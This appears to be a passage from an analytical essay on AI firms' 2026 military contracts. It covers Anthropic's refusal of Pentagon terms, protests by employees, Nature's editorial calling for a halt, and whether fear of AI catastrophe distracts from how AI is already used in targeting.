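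The contracts that came to light in 2026 give the paper better evidence for its claim that companies have become judges of risk. According to the AI Now Institute, the contracts required companies to supply "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" about the dangers of their own future products. The Pentagon will therefore hear about those dangers from companies hoping to sell it those products. Khlaaf called the idea behind this arrangement dubious.

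Hegseth and Khlaaf agree that technology executives should not decide how much risk a nation accepts in war, but they disagree about who should. Hegseth says the decision belongs to the president and his appointees. Khlaaf and West want public deliberation that includes legislatures, judges and civil society. They also mention the question of whose safety counts, which is difficult because the civilians most at risk from American targeting software live in other countries and would have no part in that deliberation.

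### Why the worried company said no

An obvious reply to Khlaaf and West is that Anthropic, the company best known for fearing a loss of control over AI, refused the Pentagon's terms. It said its product was not reliable enough for the job, which is a reason a safety engineer would recognize. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* mentions evidence that the company stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. If its concern about AI were only a way to avoid awkward questions, accepting the terms would have been far cheaper.

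The reply is fair but limited. Anthropic published no figure for how reliable an autonomous weapon would have to be, so it too left the threshold to its own judgement. It also applied the reliability argument only to weapons that nobody had yet asked Claude to run, not to the target lists Claude was helping to produce. A model too unreliable to attack a building without supervision may also be too unreliable to recommend that building as a target to an officer who has 20 seconds to consider it.

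Anthropic's long-term views are also part of why it works for the military. Amodei began his statement of refusal by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies against autocratic adversaries, and the company had put its models on classified networks before any of its rivals. Its fear that the wrong people will control advanced AI led it both to supply Claude to the Pentagon and to set the two limits, since Amodei also worries about democratic governments abusing AI. Anthropic shares the arms-race reasoning that Khlaaf and West criticize, though that reasoning didn't settle every question for the company.

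It is unclear whether the refusal protected any civilians, because the Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models on looser terms. Likewise, after Google withdrew from Maven in 2018, the programme continued with other suppliers. A company that refuses avoids taking part itself, but unless its rivals also refuse, the military buys from them instead.

### Protests by employees and a call for a halt

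Employees can sometimes limit military work across rival firms in a way that a single company can't, because the firms recruit from the same small group of engineers. Fortune reports that the established internet companies long avoided military work partly to attract and keep left-leaning staff. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but Google kept them and dropped its pledge nine months later.

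In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic with the appeals court in Washington, according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Their employers were competing for the work that Anthropic was about to lose. The court did not suspend Anthropic's exclusion, and both employers signed the classified deals in May. Employee protest seems to have lost much of its force since 2018, perhaps because more money is at stake and because a war was under way.

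In 2026 *Nature*, which had complained in 2023 about talk of "AI doomsday", published an editorial headlined "Stop the use of AI in war until laws can be agreed". According to a summary by Briefly, the editorial cited warnings from researchers who develop frontier models that these systems can't reliably operate within the laws of war, and concerns that staff at OpenAI and Google had raised publicly. It also noted that no international law deals explicitly with AI in warfare.

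The editorial is a small piece of evidence against the distraction argument, because *Nature* was now using warnings from the developers of advanced AI to argue for protecting civilians.

A halt would be hard to carry out. The CCW's expert group will not report before 2028, and the countries that blocked a treaty in Geneva are unlikely to stop using AI while they wait. A complete halt would also switch off software that shoots down incoming missiles and programs that check target lists against recent maps. A halt limited to language models in targeting would be easier to justify, because it would apply where the evidence of unreliability is strongest and would leave older defensive systems running.

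### One fear, three sets of terms

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but their companies later took different positions on military use. Anthropic refused to let its model run autonomous weapons, OpenAI asked for human responsibility for the use of force, and Google deleted its ban on using AI for weapons. A fear that all three men professed can't explain these differences, which makes a simple version of the distraction argument hard to defend. Commercial position, politics and the temperament of a few executives probably explain more.

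Three companies are too few to establish much else. Nobody knows what Anthropic or OpenAI would have done about civilian harm if their founders had never heard of superintelligence, and neither company might exist. The contracts are heavily redacted, and the companies do not publish how many people they assign to testing military uses and how many to testing pathogen risks. Those staffing numbers would be a much better test of whether the two concerns compete than any statement the chief executives have signed.

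The timing of the dispute does suggest another kind of distraction, from how the military was already using AI. Trump cut off Anthropic on 27 February, and the war against Iran began the next day. For months afterwards, politicians, judges and journalists argued about fully autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon said it did not want, and about spying on Americans. Meanwhile, officers were using Claude and Maven to find thousands of targets, with a human approving the strikes, and that use was not part of any dispute over the contracts' terms.
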